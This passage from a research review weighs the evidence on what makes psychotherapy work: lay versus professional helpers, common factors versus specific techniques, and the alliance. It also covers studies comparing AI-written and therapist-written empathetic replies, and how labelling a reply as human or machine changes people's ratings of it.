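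A later randomised trial, *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, separated the effects of training and interpersonal skill. Its 23 helpers each saw two distressed undergraduates for seven sessions. Clinical training made a negligible difference, but helpers who had scored high on interpersonal skill got better results than those who had scored low. With 46 clients this is weak evidence too, but it suggests that Strupp and Hadley's professors may have succeeded because of their interpersonal skill.

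Experience has an equally poor record. Comparing experienced and new therapists is unreliable because, as *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome* points out, they may see different clients in different settings. Following the same therapists over time is better, and Heinrich and colleagues cite two large studies of face-to-face therapy that did so. In one, with 241 therapists, outcomes fell by a trivial 0.03 standard deviations for every 100 clients a therapist had treated. In the other, with 170 therapists and 6,591 clients, they fell by 0.20.

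The second figure is a decline per 100 clients, well beyond the number most of these therapists contributed, which averaged only 39. The studies give little reason to think that therapists get worse with experience, and even less to think that practice alone makes them better. Petter and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that no characteristic of therapists, including experience, reliably predicts outcomes. Ratings of therapists' skill may not predict outcomes much better. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found that competence ratings were unrelated to patients' outcomes.

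*Therapist Experience and Knowledge Acquisition in Internet-Delivered CBT for Social Anxiety Disorder* (Andersson, Carlbring and Furmark, 2012) tested whether experience matters by randomly assigning clients to therapists. Seven of the therapists were licensed psychologists, and six were psychology students in their last semester. The clients worked through a 186-page self-help manual in nine weekly parts, and a therapist spent about 15 minutes a week on each client's homework and questions. Social anxiety fell by 1.06 standard deviations among the students' clients and by 0.98 among the psychologists' clients. The psychologists logged in about 26 times per client, compared with 33 for the students, so experience may have saved some time.

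The licensed psychologists and the students were more alike than one might expect. The psychologists averaged three years' experience and were slightly younger than the students. Everyone in both groups had already trained in CBT and treated people face to face under supervision. The researchers also estimated that they needed at least 160 clients in each group to detect a small difference, but they had 42 and 60.

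### Who stands behind the lay helper

The strongest evidence for lay counsellors comes from places where professionals are scarce. In Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench programme, lay health workers offer problem-solving therapy on wooden benches on clinic grounds. Dixon Chibanda and colleagues tested the programme in 2016 in a trial with 573 adults. Six months later, 14% of those offered the therapy had significant symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of those who got improved usual care.

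That is a much larger difference than most therapy trials find. The trial shows that lay counsellors can help a great deal, but not whether professionals would have helped more, because nobody in it saw a professional therapist. The counsellors also had training, a set method and supervisors, so the trial in effect tested laypeople delivering a system designed by professionals.

Most successful lay helpers also worked under supervision, as did the internet therapists. In Andersson's trial, the students had clinical supervision throughout. In the German trials, therapists adapted ready-made blocks of text, a supervisor checked their first two messages for every module, and the software alerted the supervisor if feedback was late. These arrangements could well be why it hardly mattered which therapist a client got. A company can't use these results to argue that its chatbot needs no clinical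 oversight, because the untrained humans in the studies mostly had it.

Another weakness is that many of these studies involved fairly easy cases. Strupp and Hadley's clients were students, as were those in the trial of interpersonal skill. Andersson and colleagues excluded people with severe depression or a serious risk of suicide. *Integration and Conclusions* reports that differences between therapists appear to be largest with more distressed clients. These differences may also grow as treatment goes on. Johns and colleagues cite a study in which therapists explained 2% of the variation among clients who had two sessions and 40% among those who had 20 or more. Professionals and laypeople have therefore mostly performed equally well in the conditions where the choice of helper seems to matter least. A well-supervised layperson is probably a fair stand-in for a therapist when someone has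 mild anxiety, but there is much less evidence for people who are suicidal or have been ill for years.

### What a human adds to a self-help programme

Internet treatment also lets researchers remove the human helper. In *guided* programmes a person sends feedback or answers questions, and in *unguided* ones the client works alone with the same material. Both Feliciano et al. and Heinrich et al. describe the advantage of guidance as a consistent finding.

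Guidance has a fairly small advantage in depression. In 2021 Eirini Karyotaki and colleagues pooled individual data from 39 trials with 9,751 participants. At the end of treatment, guided clients scored 0.8 points lower than unguided ones on a 27-point depression questionnaire, or about 0.13 standard deviations (one standard deviation was 6 points). The researchers found no clear difference after six or twelve months. Guidance made little difference to people who started with very mild symptoms and more to those who started with worse ones.

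Human guidance can matter more in other conditions. A Swedish trial assigned 181 adults with social anxiety to a psychodynamic internet programme with guidance, the same programme without it, or a waiting list. Compared with the waiting list, the effect size was 1.07 with guidance and 0.61 without, so the programme alone produced more than half of the benefit and guidance added 0.46. The guides were five students in the final semester of their training. Here too, the guided and unguided groups no longer differed at six months.

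It is unclear what the guides contribute. They may correct misunderstandings, or clients may only need to know that somebody will read their homework. Heinrich and colleagues found some evidence that clients who got longer feedback were less likely to drop out, but this may be because keen clients write more, which gives their therapist more to answer. They found no clear link between longer feedback and greater improvement.

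The weekly message may not be essential either. *Scheduled Support Versus Support on Demand in Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports a trial with 99 people with social anxiety, half of whom heard from a therapist every week while the rest could contact one if they needed to. The difference between the groups was 0.02, but the confidence interval runs from −0.37 to 0.43, so the true difference could be nearly as large as the whole benefit of guidance in the Swedish study. If the two kinds of support do work equally well, much of the benefit may come from knowing that a person is available, which an unsupervised chatbot can't offer even though it can answer at any hour.

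## Is it the technique or the relationship that helps?

It is unclear what human guides add to internet programmes, or what therapists contribute to therapy as a whole. If people improve mainly because of the techniques, an AI helper mainly has to carry them out well. But if the relationship is the main reason they improve, a chatbot could follow the manual perfectly and still lack what helps most.

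### The Dodo's verdict

The debate goes back to Saul Rosenzweig's 1936 paper, *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy*. Rosenzweig observed that every kind of therapy, from psychoanalysis to Christian Science, could point to cures, which its supporters took as proof of its theory. Because the theories contradicted one another, he suspected that therapies worked for reasons their practitioners hadn't noticed. For example, a psychoanalyst's patient might recover because the sessions let them unlearn bad social habits, which would be better evidence for Pavlov's theories than for Freud's.

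Rosenzweig suggested several ingredients that very different therapies might share. Patients can let out their feelings. Some therapists have personalities that seem to help people, and these therapists aren't confined to one school. Any consistent explanation, true or not, gives a confused person something to organise their life around. Rosenzweig also argued that the parts of a personality depend on one another, so a change in one part spreads to the rest and it may not matter much where the therapist starts.

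The motto of Rosenzweig's paper comes from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which a Dodo ends a chaotic race by announcing that "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes". The paper contains no data on whether all therapies work about equally well. Rosenzweig assumed equal success "for purposes of exposition" and called the assumption "not well-founded", since some treatments probably suited some patients better. He added in a footnote that a far more pressing problem is why every method fails in so many cases. Later writers, such as Giotakos (2025) in *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, nevertheless say that Rosenzweig observed that all therapies work about equally well.

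In 1975 Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed trials that compared one therapy with another and found that most ended in a tie, a result now known as the Dodo bird verdict. In 1997 Bruce Wampold and colleagues tested the verdict with a meta-analysis limited to *bona fide* therapies and found no significant difference between them. To count as *bona fide*, a therapy had to rest on psychological principles, have trained therapists, and be something its developers seriously offered to the profession, for example in a manual.

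Their method required giving each difference between therapies a plus or minus sign, and the choice was arbitrary. If psychodynamic therapy beats CBT by 0.3 in a trial, the result could go into the pool as 0.3 or as −0.3. Researchers can make every difference positive, which exaggerates the average, or assign the signs at random. With random signs, the average comes out near zero whether or not the therapies differ, so the only test is whether the results are more scattered than chance would make them. Results from small trials scatter widely by chance alone, which makes modest differences hard to detect.

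The method also averages across disorders. If exposure were by far the best treatment for phobias but every therapy worked equally well for depression, an analysis of mostly depression trials would still find the therapies about equally effective, and that result would be a poor basis for advising someone with a phobia.

### Wampold's contextual model

Wampold later developed the best-known modern theory of common factors, the *contextual model*. Its rival is the *medical model*, in which a therapy works by repairing a particular fault, much as an antibiotic works by killing particular bacteria. In this model, CBT relieves depression because it corrects the distorted thoughts that keep the depression going.

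In the contextual model, therapy starts with a basic bond, which requires the client to decide that the therapist is trustworthy and competent. Giotakos notes that people decide this quickly, partly from the therapist's clothes and office, and that more clients seem to quit after the first session than at any other point. Once the bond exists, therapy helps in three ways.

One is the *real relationship*, in which client and therapist are genuine with each other and see each other as they are. Contact with a caring person who won't leave when the client says something shameful is supposed to heal in itself, especially for people whose other relationships are poor.

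Therapy also creates *expectation*. The therapist explains why the client is suffering and what can be done about it. A client who accepts the explanation and believes they can manage the tasks that follow from it starts to hope. On this model, the explanation has to be convincing but doesn't have to be correct.

Finally, the client does *healthy tasks*. Interpersonal therapy gets people to repair their relationships and CBT gets them to think less harshly about themselves. Both tasks are good for almost anybody, so they can help without fixing whatever caused the disorder.

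Even on this view, a therapist needs techniques as well as kindness. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and Zac Imel's list of what an effective treatment needs, which includes a coherent explanation that the client accepts, a therapist who believes in the treatment, and actions that lead to some healthy change. A therapist with no method could offer little of this. Both models therefore call for techniques, but they differ on whether it matters which plausible technique the therapist picks.

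### Disorders where therapies differ

The best evidence that the type of therapy matters comes from looking at disorders one at a time. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) collects meta-analyses published since 2010 that compared one type of therapy with another. Ten of its 23 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The table shows eight of the 23. A positive number means the therapy named first did better.

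| Disorder | Comparison | Comparisons pooled | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Trauma-focused CBT against other therapies | 10 | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | EMDR against CBT | 11 | 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.86 |
| Eating disorders | CBT against other therapies | 11 | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Psychotic disorders | CBT against other therapies | 22 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
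| Psychotic disorders | Befriending against other therapies | 11 | −0.37 | −0.60 to −0.13 |
| Depression | CBT against other therapies | 41 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Depression | CBT against supportive therapy | 16 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.25 |
| Depression | Non-directive supportive therapy against other therapies | 30 | −0.20 | −0.32 to −0.08 |

The Dodo bird verdict holds up best for depression, where CBT and rival therapies are almost equally effective, and worst for post-traumatic stress disorder. Trauma-focused CBT and EMDR (eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing) both have patients go back over the traumatic memory. In EMDR, they do this while following the therapist's moving finger with their eyes. If going back over the memory is what helps, that would explain both treatments' results, but not why EMDR does better than CBT, a difference that is only just significant.

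The befriending result matters for AI helpers because befriending is roughly company without therapeutic technique. People with psychosis who got friendly conversation did worse than those who got a therapy, by 0.37. Non-directive support also did somewhat worse than other therapies for depression.

Therapists who favour common factors often make an exception for exposure. *Do clients train therapists to become eclectic and use the common factors?* says that no model has proved superior across a range of conditions, but mentions evidence for some therapies that emphasise exposure. The evidence is mixed, even for anxiety. In one large analysis of treatments for social anxiety, CBT beat psychodynamic therapy by 0.56, but exposure combined with social skills training did not do significantly better than psychodynamic therapy. A meta-analysis that combined the anxiety disorders found a non-significant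 advantage of only 0.14 for CBT. About 69% of the variation between its trials seemed to reflect real differences rather than chance, so CBT probably has a clear advantage in some comparisons but not in others.

Wampold's side has two replies. The first is that some of the losing therapies were not designed to succeed. Researchers who want to show that their own therapy works may compare it with an imitation that no therapist would offer a paying client. A 1998 meta-analysis found CBT better than other therapies for depression, but when Wampold and colleagues looked only at comparisons with bona fide therapies, CBT was no better.

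Researchers also tend to find that the therapy they believe in does better, which psychologists call the *allegiance effect*. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome, equivalent to an effect size of 0.54, which is larger than any difference in the table. This is a good reason to discount a result when a therapy's inventor reports that it did better than the alternatives. It doesn't prove that belief distorts results, because researchers may come to believe in a therapy after seeing it work.

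These objections are reasonable, but if every equal result counts as support for common factors and every difference is attributed to a sham comparison therapy or researcher bias, no result could count against the theory. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that nobody has checked all the meta-analyses for these problems, and that sham therapies can't explain EMDR's advantage over CBT, since both are bona fide.

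### Why ties are easy to get

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of patients needed in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect size the trial should be able to detect, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of patients.

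A trial needs about 274 patients per group, or 548 in all, to reliably detect a difference of 0.24, the rough threshold for one that matters in depression. Cuijpers and colleagues looked at 46 trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy. The average trial had 52 patients and the largest had 178. A trial with 52 patients can reliably detect only a difference of 0.79 or larger, which is more than twice the benefit of therapy over usual care.

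Suppose CBT were better than every rival by an effect size of 0.24. A trial with 52 patients would have about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference, so about 86 out of 100 such trials would end in a tie. Anyone who counted the results, as Luborsky did, would reach the Dodo bird verdict even though it was false.

Pooling the trials largely solves this problem. The 41 comparisons of CBT with other therapies for depression give a confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.08, which rules out an average difference of 0.24 in either direction. But pooling can't fix the flaws in badly run trials, and the minority of trials at low risk of bias have too few patients to detect small differences.

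Even if the therapies are equally effective, that wouldn't show that they work in the same way. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others. A therapy that improves any one of these could improve the others too, so CBT and interpersonal therapy could produce the same result in different ways. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* makes the same logical point, and Rosenzweig's argument about the interdependence of personality already implied it.

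Two therapies with different techniques might also share one specific mechanism. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* suggests that CBT and behavioural activation, which gets depressed people to take up rewarding activities again, might both work by reducing negative thinking. This fits a meta-analysis of 26 studies, in which CBT reduced dysfunctional thinking, but on most measures not significantly more than other therapies or antidepressants did. The meta-analysis offers two possible explanations. A change in thinking may be what cures depression, however it comes about, or gloomy thinking may just be a symptom that fades along with the others.

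### Taking one ingredient out

*Component studies* are a more direct test. In a dismantling study, half the patients get the full therapy and half get it with one ingredient removed. In an additive study, one group gets an existing therapy and another gets the same therapy with an ingredient added. If researchers assign patients at random and the groups end up different, that ingredient caused the difference. This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation.

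Three meta-analyses of whether a therapy's specific ingredients matter have produced mixed results. In 2001 Hyun-nie Ahn and Wampold pooled 27 studies that added or removed ingredients and found no significant effect. A 2013 meta-analysis of 66 studies also found that removing an ingredient made no significant difference, but that adding one helped slightly, and apparently more at follow-up. A team that included Wampold reanalyzed the data and could not reproduce the follow-up result. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 16 studies of depression, the full therapy did better than the reduced version, with an effect size of 0.21.

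Most of these studies were far too small. One ingredient is unlikely to help as much as the whole therapy, so a component study needs more patients than an ordinary trial, but most have had fewer. To detect a difference of 0.21 standard deviations, a study needs about 356 patients per group. Of the 22 comparisons in the 2019 meta-analysis, 16 had fewer than a tenth of the patients they needed. Only one of the 16 studies in the meta-analysis was at low risk of bias.

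Even 356 may be too low. If therapy beats usual care by 0.3, and three ingredients add equally to that effect, each contributes 0.1. Detecting an effect that small takes about 1,570 patients per group.

One unusually informative study found that adding training in handling emotions to CBT for depression improved patients' outcomes. Three others found that adding behavioural activation to therapy focused on thoughts helped. But small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size, so these results are promising but not settled.

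Pooling component studies may also be a mistake, because different studies remove different ingredients. If one ingredient is essential and nine are useless, the average effect of removing an ingredient will be close to zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

Factorial designs use patients more efficiently. To test three ingredients, a researcher assigns each patient to get or not get each one independently, which makes eight combinations. Half the patients get each ingredient, so the whole sample contributes to all three tests. The 548 patients needed to test one ingredient could then be enough to test three, as long as the effect of one doesn't depend much on the others.

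### The alliance

Supporters of common factors rely most heavily on the therapeutic alliance. Researchers measure it with questionnaires that ask clients how far they agree with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other", then check whether clients with higher scores have better outcomes. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies with about 30,000 patients. (Wampold was one of the four authors.) The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, with a confidence interval of 0.256 to 0.299.

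Squaring the correlation between alliance and outcome gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, which is 0.278² = 0.077, or about 8%. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance.

The association appears across types of therapy, clients' problems and formats. It was 0.20 in CBT and 0.24 in psychodynamic therapy after the researchers adjusted for multiple measures within studies, and the differences between types of therapy were not significant. It was weaker for people with drug and alcohol problems (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15). In a separate set of 23 samples of people treated online, by phone or by video, it was 0.275, practically the same as face to face, so it doesn't seem to depend on meeting in person.

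None of this shows that a good alliance makes people better, since clients who are already improving may warm to their therapist as a result. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they measured it near the end. This is consistent with improvement strengthening the alliance, although measures taken close together in time usually correlate more anyway. But improvement can't easily explain the whole correlation. In 66 studies that reported figures both with and without adjustment for things like initial severity and early progress, the correlation only fell from 0.25 to 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to about 5% of the variance in outcomes.

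Some other characteristic of the client may also produce both a good alliance and recovery. A person who trusts people easily may get on with the therapist and also have friends who help them recover. Newer studies partly address this by following the same client from session to session, and they find that when a client's alliance improves, their symptoms often improve afterwards. Stable traits therefore can't be the whole explanation, but events in the client's life could still affect both. Someone who reconciles with their partner might feel warmer towards everyone that week, including the therapist, and be less depressed a month later.

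*Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who form better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. Clients' willingness to trust could explain this only if some therapists had more trusting clients than others. However, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, describe the more recent studies on this question as somewhat mixed.

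An experiment would provide better evidence than any of this. Flückiger and colleagues say it can't be done, because it would be unethical to assign patients to a bad relationship. Cuijpers and colleagues are less pessimistic. They describe a possible trial that avoids this problem by having some therapists keep the alliance steady while others actively work to strengthen it.

The 8% is also weak evidence about what would happen with no relationship at all, so developers can't use it to estimate how much less a chatbot helps because no person is there. Nearly everyone in these studies had a human therapist, usually a reasonably decent one. If all therapists formed equally good alliances with all clients, the correlation would be zero, even if therapy were useless without an alliance.

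### Lambert's pie chart

Many therapists have seen a pie chart that the psychologist Michael Lambert published in 1992. It divides clients' improvement into four parts: 40% for things outside therapy, 30% for common factors, 15% for expectation or placebo effects and 15% for specific techniques. These figures were rough estimates based on Lambert's impressions of the literature, and no data directly support them, though people often quote them as measurements.

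In a 2012 meta-analysis of supportive counselling for depression, Cuijpers and colleagues estimated how much of patients' improvement came from different sources. They attributed the improvement in control groups to change that happens without therapy, the extra improvement with counselling to common factors, and any further improvement with a specific therapy to its techniques. For example, if people improved by 2 points untreated, 5 with counselling and 6 with CBT, the shares would be 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6. The actual estimates were similar, with 33% of improvement attributed to change without therapy, 50% to common factors and 17% to techniques.

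The first of those shares is fairly believable. In the 333 depression trials described earlier, control patients also improved about a third as much as treated patients. The split between common factors and techniques is much less believable. Counselling did worse mainly when the researchers favoured the other therapy, and most of the trials had a considerable risk of bias. Cuijpers and colleagues now say that neither this meta-analysis nor any other can establish the true shares.

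The benefit can't be divided up like this unless the ingredients contribute independently, and in Wampold's own model they don't, because techniques help create expectation. A therapist who removed the techniques might lose much more than 15% of the benefit, since the client would have less reason to believe in the treatment. The pie chart also shows shares of improvement, while the alliance's 8% is a share of the differences between clients, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

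### Has either side won?

Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both, though they think both probably play a part. After hundreds of studies, they write, the field seems to have been "in the pilot phase of research for five decades". To show that a factor causes recovery, researchers would need a plausible theory of how it works and evidence that it changes before symptoms do, that more of it brings more improvement, that no third variable explains the link, and that changing it in an experiment changes the outcome. No common or specific factor has met all these conditions.

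The evidence for techniques is no stronger than the evidence for the relationship. One review covered 35 studies of how therapy for depression works, which tested 39 possible mechanisms, most of them related to CBT. About half the studies found no role for the mechanism they tested, and only 17 met at least four of the reviewers' six quality standards.

Some writers still think the evidence favors common factors. An article published by IAHIP, an Irish association of humanistic and integrative psychotherapists, cites the 2019 review and acknowledges that researchers lack the statistical power to establish causes, yet it treats equal outcomes and dismantling studies as strong evidence against specific factors. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a study too small to show that an ingredient works is also too small to show that it doesn't. Laska (2014) also argued for common factors but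 called on the field to combine the two approaches.

The debate hasn't changed much since. Herbener and Damholdt (2025) reviewed it in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* before applying it to AI, and declined to take a side. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, a study protocol from 2026, still presents the contextual and medical models as the two competing views.

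For now, the most defensible view is probably that technique matters more for some disorders than for others. The choice of technique seems to matter for post-traumatic stress disorder and perhaps for some anxiety disorders. For depression, it seems to matter little which serious therapy someone gets, and nobody has shown why.

### What each view predicts about an AI helper

Developers therefore have to choose a school of therapy for an AI without knowing what makes therapy work, which *Waiting for a digital therapist* calls the problem of the confused therapist. Human trainees face the same uncertainty, but they choose for themselves. Anyone who trains a model on transcripts of successful therapy must also first decide what counts as success.

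If specific factors account for most of therapy's benefit, an AI helper that carries out the right technique correctly should provide most of that benefit, whether or not users feel close to it. It should do best where the technique is clear and matters most, as with phobias, and it should clearly outperform a friendly chatbot that offers no treatment. Psychiatric Times' *Psychotherapies Can No Longer Afford to Compete With Each Other* (2026), by a psychiatrist and a psychology student, predicts roughly this pattern. It suggests that AI may match or exceed human clinicians on phobias and panic, at least in accessibility, consistency and cost-effectiveness, but not in work that needs trust and emotional safety.

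If common factors produce most of therapy's benefit, it should matter little which plausible therapy the AI offers, and a trial of two AI-delivered therapies can test this. But users' beliefs about the AI should matter a lot. Herbener and Damholdt describe two ways an AI might fall short however well it imitates a therapist's words. There is a *genuineness gap* when users know that nothing behind the kind words likes them, so the kindness isn't evidence that they are likeable. There is a *credibility gap* when users don't regard a machine as a legitimate source of treatment, and so expect less from it. Giotakos is more optimistic and argues that building more of the common factors into AI therapy would make it work better.

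The contextual model leaves room for AI therapy, though people sometimes assume otherwise. Replacing the therapist with a program clearly threatens only one of the model's three pathways, the real relationship. A program can still give a convincing explanation and get someone to phone a friend or go for a walk. If the model is right, AI helpers should do some good but fall furthest short for lonely people, who have the most to gain from a real relationship and may also be some of the keenest users.

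The evidence on programmes without a human guide is thin. In a trial with people who had only mild distress, *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* found that a stronger alliance predicted better outcomes when a clinician gave support by video, but not consistently when the support came as text or when there was no guide. A bond with software may help less than a bond with a person, but many of these programmes can't hold a conversation, so the result may not apply to modern language models.

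AI helpers could also help settle whether technique or relationship matters more. In 2006 Dianne Chambless and Paul Crits-Christoph defended the focus on technique by arguing that a therapist's method is the only part of therapy that can be taught, tested in an experiment and passed on to others. When the helper is software, developers can do this with other parts of therapy too. They can give thousands of users the same CBT exercise in a warm or a neutral tone, or tell half of them that a person wrote the replies (if an ethics committee allows the deception). They can also switch single techniques on and off. A popular app could recruit 1,570 people per group fairly easily, which would be difficult for a clinic. The results would apply mainly to AI helpers, because people may respond differently to warmth from a human.

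## Can an AI supply the relationship?

Researchers have already run small versions of some of these experiments, mostly with single written replies. The results bear on what *Waiting for a digital therapist* calls the problem of a non-human therapist, which is whether developers can break the human side of therapy into parts, such as trust, empathy and respect, and get a machine to imitate each one. AI systems do well on the parts that show in a single message. There is much less evidence on the parts that take weeks to develop or that require the helper to disagree with the client.

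### Sounding empathetic

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with 13 professionals, most of them trained in clinical psychology. Each professional wrote replies to nine of 18 short scenes from couple therapy, knowing that they were competing with a machine. For each scene, other professionals in the group then voted for the best human reply, and the research team chose the best of several GPT-4 replies. In March 2024, 830 American adults read either the human or the AI reply to each scene. They rated it on five questions, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, and guessed who had written it.

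Their guesses were barely better than chance, as they recognised 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also scored higher, with 27.7 against 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35. That gap is about a third of a point on each seven-point question, though the published effect size of 1.63 makes it sound much larger. GPT-4's replies were also nearly twice as long. When software scored the replies for empathy and connection, GPT-4's lead was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for length and parts of speech, though with only 36 replies these estimates are very rough.

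*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* found a similar result with real questions. It compared therapists' answers from a public forum with answers to the same questions from versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama from 2024 or earlier. Both the 150 ordinary users and the 23 licensed therapists who rated the answers generally found the models' clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The comparison was easier for the AI than in Hatch's study, because therapists answering strangers on a forum may not be at their best, and the researchers picked a therapist's answer at random when a question had several. Despite these ratings, 76% of the users said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, and none strongly preferred a chatbot. Of the therapists, 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice people get in a therapy session.

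The AI's lead nearly vanished in a study with specialist raters and replies of about equal length. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, wrote five messages from imaginary patients in an internet CBT programme for persistent physical symptoms. Danish psychologists answered them, spending 15 to 25 minutes on each, and so did Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. On a five-point scale, 54 clinicians rated the overall quality of the AI's replies at 4.00 and the psychologists' at 3.96. The AI scored slightly higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower on helpfulness, though the helpfulness difference could easily be chance.

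These clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI ones. They often took an informal or uneven style as a sign of a human author, and such quirks had been deliberately kept in the translation from Danish. The licensed clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) did worse, guessing at about chance level.

Keeping up a conversation is harder than writing one caring message, because a good listener also adapts to the other person. People who get on tend to talk more alike as they go. *Can AI Be Your Therapist?* (Hardesty, 2025) reports on a study in which 26 students did CBT exercises with GPT-3.5. The model adapted its language to the students' less than therapists do with clients, and less than amateur supporters do on Reddit. But GPT-3.5 was already old when the study came out, so current models may well do better.

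### When people know it is a machine

Hatch's raters gave much higher scores to replies that they believed a therapist had written, whoever the real author was.

| Actual author | Rater believed a therapist wrote it | Rater believed ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |

Ratings differed by an average of 5.7 points depending on whether people believed a human or a machine had written the reply, more than three times the difference by actual author. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. Some people may have marked a reply down because they thought a machine had written it, and others may have decided a machine had written it because they didn't like it.

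Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, avoided this problem by choosing the labels themselves. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a reply written by a language model, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect appeared with several models and with short and long replies, and came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also thought less of it.

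Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) got odder results in *Revealing the source*, though they are sometimes taken to have found the same thing. They had 140 people rate replies from GPT-3.5 and from clinical psychology students, and let them believe that human counsellors had written everything. The participants rated GPT-3.5 higher on authenticity, professionalism and practicality. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same replies again, this time knowing who had written them. They now rated the human replies higher on authenticity, by 0.45 standard deviations, and the differences in professionalism and practicality were no longer significant.

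However, ratings of the AI's replies had hardly changed. Ratings of the human replies had risen by 0.42 to 0.57 standard deviations, even though participants had already believed that humans wrote them. Perhaps human advice seems more valuable next to a machine's. Something else could also have changed in six months, and the study had no comparison group that rated the replies twice without learning the source.

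The label may matter less when people have a whole conversation. In *Beyond the Assigned Label*, 187 people had a single session with a chatbot, and ratings did not differ significantly between those who knew it was an AI and those who thought it was human. But if the two groups were equal in size, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest drop in ratings due to the AI label.

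People also tend to choose human empathy when they can. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, repeatedly asked participants to imagine an upsetting event and then choose whether to read a response from a human or from an AI, which in the first study was GPT-4o. Participants chose the human more often but gave the AI's responses higher ratings. In the first study the human responses came from undergraduates, but the pattern also held with responses selected for their quality, some of them by trained crisis responders. The ratings may flatter the AI a little, because they come from the occasions when people had picked it. In another experiment, which Nautilus describes, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human response. (Someone in distress usually needs one sooner.)

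AI replies therefore benefit from their wording but suffer when readers know an AI wrote them, and these effects may roughly cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were labeled accurately.

### Does somebody have to be there?

The genuineness gap that Herbener and Damholdt describe is a reason to think it can be rational to value the same words less when a machine wrote them. People form their picture of themselves partly from how others seem to see them. If a client confesses something shameful and expects disgust, but the therapist stays warm, the client may conclude that they are more likeable than they thought. This only works if the client believes that the therapist has understood them and really means it, which is hard to believe of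 a chatbot.

Clients can't be sure that a human therapist's acceptance is sincere either. Therapists learn to be accepting as part of their training, and clients pay for their time. Clients know this, and many seem to benefit anyway.

Other researchers, including Wenger and colleagues, argue that the benefit depends less on whether empathy is real than on whether the person receiving it feels comforted and understood. An AI also doesn't get tired of listening or avoid people whose problems are upsetting. Even Herbener and Damholdt's argument gives this view some support, because the gap they describe depends on the client's awareness that no one is there. They accept that people differ in how far they treat an AI as having a mind, and they cite a study in which people who did not implicitly think of a chatbot as conscious found its support less helpful. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot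 may therefore get much of the benefit, whether or not it understands anything.

Telling users that an AI helper is a person would be a bad idea even if it improved their experience at first, because they might find out. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* (2026) reports interviews with young people about supportive messages for those at risk of suicide. One interviewee compared an undisclosed AI to a cutout put up in place of a human being, and said it would make a person feel more alone because "even the person that's supposed to be there isn't really there". For that interviewee, discovering the deception might be worse than getting no message.

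Some philosophers deny that the recipient's attitude settles the matter. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* gives the example of a parent, whose empathy is valuable to a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. This is true, but much of the value surely comes from what the parent does as a result, such as getting up in the night. A therapist's concern can also lead to action, such as phoning a client who has missed two sessions. A chatbot that only answers messages takes no such action, however caring its answers sound.

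The evidence suggests that knowing no one is there takes away some of the comfort, but not all of it, especially when the comfort consists of shared feeling. The claim that care never counts unless someone is there is therefore too strong, at least as a claim about whether people feel better. How much this matters for recovery is unknown, because these experiments measured how people felt about a message, not whether their depression lifted.

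### Scoring the bond

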